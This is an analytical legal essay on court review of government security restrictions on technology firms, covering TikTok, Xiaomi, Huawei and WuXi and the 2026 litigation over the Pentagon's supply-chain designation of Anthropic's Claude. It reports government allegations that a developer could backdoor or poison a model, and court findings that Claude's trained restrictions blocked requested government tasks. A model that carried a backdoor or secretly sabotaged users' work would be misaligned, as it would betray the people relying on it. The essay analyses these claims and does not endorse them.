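In nearly all these cases, the challengers argued that the information the government wanted to restrict was already out. Justice White gave this some weight in 1971. He doubted that an injunction would prevent much harm, because the newspapers had already begun publishing and many unauthorized people had the documents. Warren considered the argument but rejected it on the evidence. Richey refused to consider it, and the Fifth Circuit largely avoided it. The gun files were still on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, but the Fifth Circuit noted that the injunction the group wanted would also let it post new files.

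Warren gave the best reasons for caution about the argument. He thought an article that correctly assembles scattered facts may be more useful than the facts alone, because someone has to know which ones matter. He also thought a delay could be valuable even if other countries would eventually get the bomb anyway. Both points could apply to an AI model that draws on public research to give a novice working instructions for a cyberattack. The model could still add something even if each piece of information was already available.

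A rival model with the same abilities is better evidence, and Anthropic pointed to such models when officials restricted Fable 5. The relevant comparison is between what an adversary could do with the restricted model and with the best alternative, including how much time and skill each would take. Under *Junger*, that comparison bears directly on whether a restriction would reduce the harm. A judge could ask for it while still accepting that cyberattacks are a grave threat.

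Availability also depends on how a developer releases a model. Once the weights are on the internet, anyone can copy them, so an order to take them down may accomplish little. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access at any time, so a restriction may still work months after release.

### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Government lawyers defending a capability claim under the APA are likely to cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never escape, although no permanent repository existed yet. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the commission was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science," and that a court reviewing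 such predictions "must generally be at its most deferential."

O'Connor deferred both because the science was difficult and because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and offset it with pessimistic assumptions about other stages of the fuel cycle. She also distinguished scientific predictions from "simple findings of fact." By that distinction, the government's test results for Heron's model are findings of fact, while the government's forecast about foreign spies is closer to the kind of prediction she meant.

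An agency with little experience in AI could have trouble showing that its decision falls "within its area of special expertise." The Commerce Department knows a great deal about how goods reach forbidden buyers, which is a reason to defer to it on claims about access, but not necessarily on claims about what a model can do. It could rely on technical staff elsewhere in the government, such as the National Security Agency's hacking specialists. The case for deference would then depend on whether those specialists had tested the model and whether the secretary's decision matched their findings. If the secretary acted on a phone call from a rival company, *Baltimore Gas* would offer much less support for deference.

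An expert agency can still lose in court. In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the D.C. Circuit set aside the same commission's finding that a permanent nuclear waste site would be available when necessary, because the commission had not considered the consequences if no site were ever built. The judges required it to examine those consequences but did not make their own forecast.

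### Are code, weights and answers speech?

How closely courts scrutinize an AI restriction depends partly on whether it restricts speech. Courts have usually applied intermediate scrutiny to speech restrictions aimed at what a program can do. A restriction aimed at the information people get from a model could face the stricter test that Chief Justice Roberts used in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

Source code has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection, but developers can establish that the amendment applies and still lose. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech. It nevertheless upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

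Model weights are harder to classify, and the law professor Vagle was right to call their status uncertain in 2026. People write source code to be read, but weights are not readable in that way, so they seem closer to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, whose status Fletcher expressly left undecided in *Bernstein*. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study and modify them, much as cryptographers publish programs. This comparison is more persuasive for a laboratory sharing a model with other scientists than for a company selling access to a model whose weights it keeps secret.

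A model's answers look more like ordinary speech, but it is not obvious whose speech they are, because the developer did not write them and may not know what they contain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the words were speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive information. This may be a better argument for developers because it does not depend on treating a machine as a speaker. It would help less if the only users affected were foreigners abroad, who generally have no First Amendment rights.

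The argument weakens further when a model acts for its user. If Heron's model explains how a type of software flaw works, restricting the explanation resembles restricting a textbook. If the model breaks into a power company's network on command, the user receives a service, and the government can say it is regulating hacking. Many models do both, so a court might protect the explanations while letting the government restrict the tools that carry out attacks.

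A judge can also assume that the First Amendment applies without deciding whether it does, as Richey did in *Karn* and the Supreme Court did with TikTok in 2025. The level of scrutiny may matter less than the proof a judge demands. Richey and Martin both chose intermediate scrutiny for encryption code, but only Martin asked for evidence that the restriction would help.

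## How have courts judged claims that a company's technology is a security risk?

Courts have usually accepted the government's forecasts about what a foreign power might do through a company. They have ruled against the government when officials misread their own evidence or used a power that Congress had not given them.

Most of the leading cases involve supplier claims against Chinese or Russian companies, which officials feared Beijing or Moscow would use to spy on Americans, disrupt their networks or influence what they saw. Judges have had fewer chances to examine pure access claims, partly because export controls are exempt from APA review. These are only a few selected cases, so they cannot show how often the government wins.

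### A chili sauce maker and a misread percentage

In January 2021 the Defense Department put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies." An executive order barred Americans from buying shares of companies on the list. The department gave its reasons only after Xiaomi sued, in a two-page memo. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the restrictions. He noted that the memo misquoted the statute and relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report.

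One reason the Defense Department gave for calling Xiaomi a military company was that it planned to invest in 5G and artificial intelligence, which the department called essential to modern military operations. Judge Contreras replied that Xiaomi's competitors were selling phones with the same technologies. By the department's reasoning, almost any Chinese technology company could be a military company, and perhaps even American companies with Chinese subsidiaries could be.

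The other was that a Chinese ministry had named Xiaomi's founder an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics." More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the leaders of an infant formula company and a well-known chili sauce brand.

Contreras also concluded that the statute did not cover Xiaomi. The government conceded that the Chinese military did not own or control Xiaomi, but argued that the two were "affiliated" because they could share a common purpose. Contreras held that affiliation required effective control or common ownership, a definition close to the one in the department's regulations. He doubted that serious security interests were at stake, because the government could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state.

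Two months later, Contreras blocked the listing of a second company, the Chinese software maker Luokung, in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Dept. of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021). The department had first misspelled the company's name as "Luokong" and had to correct the entry, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). The Federalist Society's *Injunctions Highlight Challenge Targeting China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* explains that the department this time had five pieces of evidence showing that Luokung worked on technology with military uses or had partners with ties to the Chinese state. Contreras found the ties too remote, and again refused to treat technology with military uses as proof of a military connection.

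The government later agreed to take Xiaomi off the list. Luokung dropped its suit in June 2021, after a new executive order let Americans buy its stock again, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense*.

The Federalist Society article raised the concern that such rulings would frustrate Congress's aims. China requires private companies to advance its military goals, but outsiders often cannot see how closely the Communist Party directs a particular company. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, testified that Congress could loosen the definition and reduce the department's burden of proof.

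Congress has since loosened the definition. The Defense Department now keeps its list under a newer law, section 1260H, which since December 2024 has covered companies "in close formal or informal association" with the Chinese military or certain state bodies. This is close to the reading Contreras rejected, so a company in Xiaomi's position would have a weaker statutory argument today.

A listed company could still win on the facts. The Defense Department added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that tests and makes drugs for pharmaceutical firms, to the list in June 2026. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that his review had to be "extremely deferential." But he checked the department's sources and found that it had misread them in all three of its reasons for listing the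 company.

An investment fund had put 5.32% of its own money into WuXi's shares, but the department wrongly said that a Chinese state-owned aviation company held 5.32% of WuXi through the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund's investment bought about 0.001% of the company, and that a 5.32% stake would have cost more than 40 times the fund's total assets.

The department also said that WuXi had won approval for drug studies with universities supervised by China's defense science agency, and for one with a military hospital. Its source was a table of government approvals that listed other companies as the applicants and WuXi only as a "third-party laboratory." The same table listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of those universities, and Boasberg observed that the department's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

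Boasberg did not decide whether WuXi was dangerous, or whether work as an outside laboratory could ever count as a close association. He left the department free to list WuXi again if it described the evidence accurately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that officials also had other ways to bring WuXi under federal restrictions on biotechnology suppliers.

### The 2020 bans on TikTok and WeChat

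In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA, the emergency powers law, against two Chinese-owned apps, the video platform TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The Commerce Department then wrote rules that would have made both apps largely unusable in the United States.

A group of WeChat users sued in San Francisco to stop the ban. Many spoke mainly Chinese and had no practical substitute for the app. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found considerable evidence that China threatened American security, but only modest evidence about WeChat itself. She blocked the ban in September because the users had raised serious First Amendment questions. Even under intermediate scrutiny, she found, the government had shown little reason why it needed to cut off every user. It could, for example, have kept the app off government devices.

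TikTok won on narrower grounds. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington concluded that the ban probably violated IEEPA's protections for informational materials and personal communications. He too thought the evidence about China was stronger than the evidence about the company. In December he added that the Commerce Department had failed to consider obvious alternatives. In Philadelphia, Judge Wendy Beetlestone also blocked the ban at the request of three people who made TikTok videos. She said the government had described the threat in hypothetical terms.

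The TikTok ban never took effect (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A separate order required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business. No court ruled on that order, because the parties paused the case to negotiate.

### Forecasts that courts accepted

Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company, makes antivirus software, which needs access to almost every file on a computer. The Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies in September 2017 to remove Kaspersky's products, and Congress banned federal use of them three months later. Kaspersky argued that Congress's ban violated the Constitution's prohibition on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish someone without a trial.

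In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had banned Kaspersky's software from federal networks to protect them, not to punish the company. The court reasoned that Russia might exploit the software with or without Kaspersky's help, and that Congress did not have to wait for an attack. The court did not examine the evidence behind the department's separate order, because Congress's ban would have kept Kaspersky out even if the court had canceled that order.

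The other main government wins involved the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet networks. In 2019 the FCC barred carriers from using certain federal subsidies to buy equipment from companies it considered security threats, and it proposed to include the Chinese manufacturer Huawei among them. Huawei objected that a communications regulator had no authority to judge national security.

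In *Huawei Technologies USA v. FCC* (2021), Huawei challenged a rule that barred the use of federal telecom subsidies to buy equipment from companies the FCC designated as security threats. It argued that the FCC lacked the authority and expertise to judge national security. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan of the Fifth Circuit wrote that this objection gave the court pause, but he upheld the rule because the safety of telephone networks is part of the FCC's job and the commission had drawn on the views of security agencies. He relied on *Chevron*, since overruled, to accept the FCC's reading of its powers. He did not review the FCC's finding that Huawei was a threat, which was still provisional when the company sued.

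The FCC went further with China Telecom (Americas), the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier. In 2021 it revoked the company's authorization to carry calls within the United States and abroad. The FCC reasoned that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications. It also found that the company had broken promises to US security officials and had not been candid with them. The company wanted a live hearing, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2022 that an exchange of written evidence was enough.

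The same court reached a similar result in *Pacific Networks v. FCC* (2023), which concerned two smaller carriers ultimately owned by the Chinese state. The FCC considered letting them keep operating under a security agreement but decided it could not trust them to comply. The judges did not require proof that either carrier had already spied for China.

The FCC could support these forecasts with evidence about who owned the carriers, what their equipment could reach and whether they had kept earlier commitments, not just a claim that China is hostile. A company can dispute each of these points, but a judge who finds them adequately supported has little basis for rejecting the forecast.

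### DJI and the redacted page

The drone maker DJI lost most of its challenge to the Pentagon's list. Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. DOD* (Garcia, 2026) upheld most of that decision on appeal.

DJI and the department disagreed over whether DJI had received help from China's military planning apparatus. The department relied on a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers" and that such centers enjoyed tax breaks and cash subsidies. DJI replied that being eligible for benefits did not mean it had received any. Garcia thought the department could reasonably infer that DJI had received some, given the article's wording and DJI's history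 of seeking other subsidies.

This was thin evidence too, but unlike the figure for WuXi's ownership, the department's reading of it was plausible.

DJI also complained that the department had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same status. Garcia answered that officials do not have to investigate every comparable company before acting against one. The precedents DJI cited applied only when an agency had already considered similar cases and treated them differently. An AI developer that points to an equally capable rival should therefore try to show that officials examined the rival's model and chose not to act against it.

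DJI won one point on appeal. The department's report had a section on how DJI contributed to China's defense industry, but everything except the heading was blacked out in the public version. Friedman had upheld this finding using the arguments of the government's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report. The D.C. Circuit held that he could not, because nobody outside the government knew whether those were the department's real reasons. The court did not find the listing arbitrary, but it sent the issue back so that Friedman could examine the classified explanation and consider whether DJI or its lawyers could see some of it.

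### TikTok's second case

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that made it illegal for app stores and internet hosting companies to support TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. The law named TikTok and ByteDance, and it let the president apply similar rules to certain other apps controlled by foreign adversaries (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

The government argued that TikTok was a security risk because China could collect sensitive data about the app's 170 million American users and secretly alter what they saw. It relied on Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with the state, on ByteDance's conduct elsewhere and on China's record of collecting data about Americans. It had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States.

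TikTok had offered a less drastic solution, a draft security agreement under which the American company Oracle would have stored US users' data and inspected TikTok's software. After long negotiations, officials concluded that they could not verify compliance, partly because the software had about two billion lines of code. TikTok argued that this conclusion was too pessimistic and that a court should make the government prove the agreement would fail.

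The D.C. Circuit panel agreed that the law was constitutional but disagreed about which test to apply (Ginsburg and Srinivasan 2024). Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, assumed that strict scrutiny applied and held that both of the government's reasons satisfied it. He gave great weight to the judgment of Congress and the executive that the draft agreement was inadequate. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan would have applied intermediate scrutiny, partly because the United States has long restricted foreign control of broadcasting.

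Six weeks later, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In an unsigned opinion, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress could object to China's collection of data without objecting to anything people said on TikTok.

The second reason did concern what people saw, but the Court avoided ruling on it by finding that Congress would have passed the law just to protect Americans' data. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that the Court had not endorsed the argument about secret manipulation. He warned that what one person calls manipulation another may call "editorial discretion."

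TikTok also argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying because China had better ways to spy. The Court replied that the government's prediction only had to be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet obtained data through the app. The Court similarly deferred to Congress's choice of a forced sale over the draft agreement.

The government had filed classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers could not see. Both courts said they relied only on the public record. Gorsuch welcomed this and called secret evidence an obvious constitutional concern, but neither court ruled out its use. Judges still had to trust the government a good deal, since much of the public record consisted of officials' sworn conclusions about what China might do.

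In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court stressed "the inherent narrowness" of its holding, because TikTok's size and ties to a foreign adversary set it apart. An AI company could cite this passage to distinguish its own case. The government could reply that a chatbot also collects a great deal of private information. The government's argument would be weaker if it objected to the chatbot's answers, because the Court never decided whether fear of manipulation alone could justify the law against TikTok.

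### Which features went with closer review?

| Company and year | Power used | Main evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2018 | Act of Congress | Russian influence; access to files | Bill of attainder | Government won |
| WeChat users, 2020 | IEEPA | Modest evidence about the app | First Amendment, intermediate scrutiny | Government lost |
| TikTok, 2020 | IEEPA | Mostly about China in general | Limits in IEEPA; later also the APA | Government lost |
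| Xiaomi, 2021 | Pentagon list | Founder's award; 5G and AI plans | APA | Government lost |
| Luokung, 2021 | Pentagon list | Five items on technology and partners | APA | Government lost |
| Huawei, 2021 | FCC subsidy rule | Network risks; security agencies' views | APA, with *Chevron* | Government won |
| China Telecom, 2022 | FCC revocation | State ownership; broken promises | APA and due process | Government won |
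| Pacific Networks, 2023 | FCC revocation | State ownership; lack of candor | APA and due process | Government won |
| TikTok, 2025 | Act of Congress | Chinese law; failed negotiations | First Amendment, strict then intermediate scrutiny | Government won |
| DJI, 2025–26 | Pentagon list | Subsidy article; one redacted finding | APA and due process | Government mostly won |
| WuXi, 2026 | Pentagon list | Misread shareholding and laboratory records | APA | Government lost |

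The government's five losses were all preliminary injunctions, so the judges decided only that the challengers were likely to win or, in WeChat's case, had raised serious questions about the merits.

A poor record is the factor most clearly associated with a government loss, but this is partly circular, because how poor a record looks depends on how closely the judge checks it. The record in WuXi's case looks careless because Judge Boasberg read the web pages that the department had cited. A more trusting judge might have repeated the 5.32% figure, and the listing would have seemed well supported.

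Courts have also blocked restrictions that did not fit the statute, as with Xiaomi and the first TikTok ban. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled for a bidder, Q2 Impact, because the government had misread a ban on contractors that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment. The court did not have to question whether the equipment was dangerous. The FCC had an easier task in its cases because Congress had told it to serve the public interest, a much broader standard than a definition of "affiliated."

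A free speech claim is more likely to change the test a court applies than the outcome of the case. Judge Beeler, reviewing the WeChat ban in 2020, and the Supreme Court, reviewing the TikTok ban in 2025, both applied intermediate scrutiny, but only Beeler thought the government probably had to try something narrower. By the time of the TikTok case, the government could say it had spent years negotiating over a narrower option.

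Congress's involvement may explain more of the difference between TikTok's two cases. In 2020 the president used a law that protected informational materials, while in 2024 Congress wrote a new law for TikTok and could leave out that protection. But the evidence had also grown, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Congress. Congressional action also does not always help the government. In WuXi's case, Boasberg reasoned that Congress had set conditions for the Pentagon's list and that enforcing them respected Congress's judgment.

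There is less evidence about whether American companies do better, because nearly all these challengers had foreign owners or parents. Xiaomi and WuXi won despite being Chinese. Kayhan Space, an American company that had applied for a federal small-business research award, lost. According to the National Law Review, the Air Force had cited foreign connections from the mid-2000s, long before the company existed, and the court deferred to the Air Force's security assessment. Anthropic, also American, both won and lost in court in 2026.

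Courts' deference seems to depend at least as much on what officials had to show as on the company's nationality. The Pentagon's list requires a present connection to the Chinese state, which a judge can often check in documents. The FCC could act on a prediction about what China might make a carrier do. If the Pentagon said that a foreign military owned part of Heron Labs, a judge could look at the shareholder records. A claim that Heron's American managers might sabotage its model would be harder to check. But it would also lack much of what made the predictions about China persuasive, such as laws that force companies to help the state and evidence of the state's past behavior.

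## Why did two courts disagree about the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude?

The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk largely because they applied different statutes, and the statute before the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more discretion. They also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, which the difference in statutes does not explain. The California court found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had reacted to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

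### From contract dispute to security finding

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a good relationship at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let these agencies use Claude in ways it forbids to the public, such as for offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

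In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

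Anthropic and the Pentagon then quarreled over the January 3, 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the defense contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. The Pentagon took this as a sign that Anthropic might interfere, while Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* points out that public statements about the operation gave the company good reason to ask whether its technology had been used.

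On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. He met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," but gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

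The next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

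The written justification followed on Monday, March 2, in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors." He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for an "approval role" in operations, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

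Hegseth made his formal determinations the day after the memorandum, and Anthropic learned of them on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the California court found

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the government's measures on March 26. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the statute let officials brand an American company a potential adversary. She issued her final ruling on August 27, after the government had filed its administrative record.

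Lin first considered the claim that Anthropic could sabotage Claude during an operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, had explained in a sworn statement why it could not. Once the Pentagon installs a model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Instead of patching the model like ordinary software, the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test on prompts resembling real tasks before they approve it.

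The government offered no evidence against any of this. Michael had not explained how a backdoor would work, or why the Pentagon's tests would miss one. An audit of the Anthropic software already in use had found no reported wrongdoing.

The government then changed its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His second declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the danger of new versions. By the summer, government lawyers said that access to a model already in use was not the Pentagon's "true concern." They now feared that Anthropic would secretly "poison" a future model to reflect its own moral and policy views.

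Lin thought this fear would not justify skipping a hearing, because the Pentagon decides when to install each new model. She also thought it was no reason to single out Anthropic, since many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. Anthropic stood out, in her view, because it had asked questions and argued in public.

She concluded that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252 of title 10, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Two years later, the Pentagon's own instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." A supplier that openly insists on a contract term is doing something quite different from sabotaging or subverting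 a system.

Hegseth had also skipped steps. The statute required him to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He stated that no such measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives, and his six identical letters to congressional committees mentioned none. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael provided it instead, though he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

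On pretext, Lin relied on the census case and the order of events. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael supplied the reasons the following Monday, and the formal finding came on Tuesday. Before then, no agency had recorded a supply chain concern in several years of dealings with Anthropic. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed about being "very close" to a deal two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, and that in April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

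Lin also thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed that he did not really fear Anthropic, because he was treating the company as essential to national security. This seems weaker evidence than the email. The Pentagon could need Claude and still distrust Anthropic, and that distrust would matter more the more it needed Claude.

Lin's constitutional findings went further than her reading of the statute. She held that Anthropic's public statements had substantially motivated the government's actions, so the government had to prove that it would have done the same without them. The government argued that the contract dispute alone would have led it to take those actions. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years without any official calling the company a risk. The idea of a designation came up only after newspapers reported the dispute,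 and both Hegseth and Michael complained about the company's public conduct.

The government has more freedom when it manages its own contractors than when it regulates the public, so courts weigh its need to run its operations against a contractor's right to speak. Lin refused to apply this more lenient test because Hegseth had tried to cut Anthropic off from private business unrelated to the military, but she added that Anthropic would win even under it. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer declined to say yes or no.

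She also found a due process violation, relying on *Ralls* and *Hesai*. Officials had rested their assessment on a basic mistake about how Claude works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked.

Lin rejected the claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She otherwise ruled for Anthropic, granting a permanent injunction and canceling both Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. She refused to delay her order by even seven days, noting that the government had identified no harm from the earlier injunction in the five months it had been in effect.

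### What the D.C. Circuit decided

In Washington, Anthropic was challenging a separate exclusion under section 4713 of title 41, part of the 2018 supply chain law. It asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that exclusion while the case proceeded. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused, with no recorded dissent.

The D.C. Circuit judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later. As in *Winter*, the sonar case, they compared the harm to each side. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but questioned how much. Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of them, and he had boasted to his staff that Claude was second in the App Store. The judges weighed this "relatively contained" loss against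 the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict."

The government's victory was limited, since the judges also said that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and agreed to hear the case quickly. They told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness," according to WFMD.

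At the May 19 hearing, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Rao called it "a fundamental black box," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Henderson said she could not for the life of her see any evidence of malice, according to Law&amp;Crime.

The panel ruled for the Pentagon two to one on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, began with the text of section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. He read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow," according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association. On that reading neither word requires a bad motive,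 and Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

On that reading, Anthropic itself had supplied much of the evidence. The D.C. Circuit explained that the company blocks Claude from certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and trains it to follow written principles that Anthropic calls a constitution. The majority found that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion." It also thought the quarrel over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

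Judge Lin had looked at similar evidence and found it much weaker. The refusals that the government stressed in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had helped fix the problem, and nothing showed that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Michael's account of the operation rested on a remark by one unnamed executive to a contractor. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

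Anthropic assured the D.C. Circuit that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'" Judge Katsas thought this did not settle the matter. He wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," so it needs new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains one.

The 2018 law has the same requirement about less intrusive measures, but the majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" to spare the Pentagon the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each of its main contractors.

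The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterwards because it needed to move quickly. On free speech, it agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but saw no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. In the passage Reason reprinted, Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a large contract and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when the talks failed.

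Katsas said that rhetoric like that in Hegseth's post "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official acted lawfully. He thought that the post, even taken at face value, was mainly about access to Claude, since Hegseth had called Anthropic a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the government.

Henderson, who had written *Ralls*, dissented on the meaning of the statute. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and read it to cover "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what its restrictions were. Henderson called this a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of terms the government disliked, and she did not think Congress had meant the law to apply to it. Because she would have ruled for Anthropic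 on this ground, she did not address the free speech claim.

She also warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### What the statutes explain

| | Section 3252, in California | Section 4713, in the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What it might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
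| Intended effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none, though the Constitution may | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable after an urgent one |
| Less intrusive measures | Written finding that none are reasonably available | The same |
| Measures the court reviewed | The president's ban, Hegseth's directive and the designation | The Pentagon's exclusion |

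An American company is plainly a "person," but it is hard to call one an "adversary" for bargaining openly. Subverting a system also sounds more hostile than manipulating one. Katsas relied on these differences and wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. He might therefore have agreed with her about the definition had he been applying section 3252.

The definitions also changed which facts mattered. Lin asked whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude, so it was important that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. Katsas asked whether Anthropic might openly limit what Claude does. Testing can reveal such limits but cannot remove them, so the evidence that weighed most against the Pentagon in California helped Anthropic much less in Washington.

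Suppose Heron Labs sells the Army a model trained never to attack a hospital's computers, and says so in the contract. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, Heron poses no supply chain risk unless officials have reason to suspect a hidden trick. The majority reads section 4713 more broadly, so the restriction itself can count as a risk even though Heron disclosed it.

The courts also reviewed measures of very different breadth. The exclusion before the Washington court applied to the Pentagon and to contractors' work for it, so contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Lin reviewed a ban covering every federal agency, including ones with no security role, and an order telling private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. The government admitted that no statute authorized that order. Such sweeping measures made punishment a more plausible motive and would be hard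 to defend under either law.

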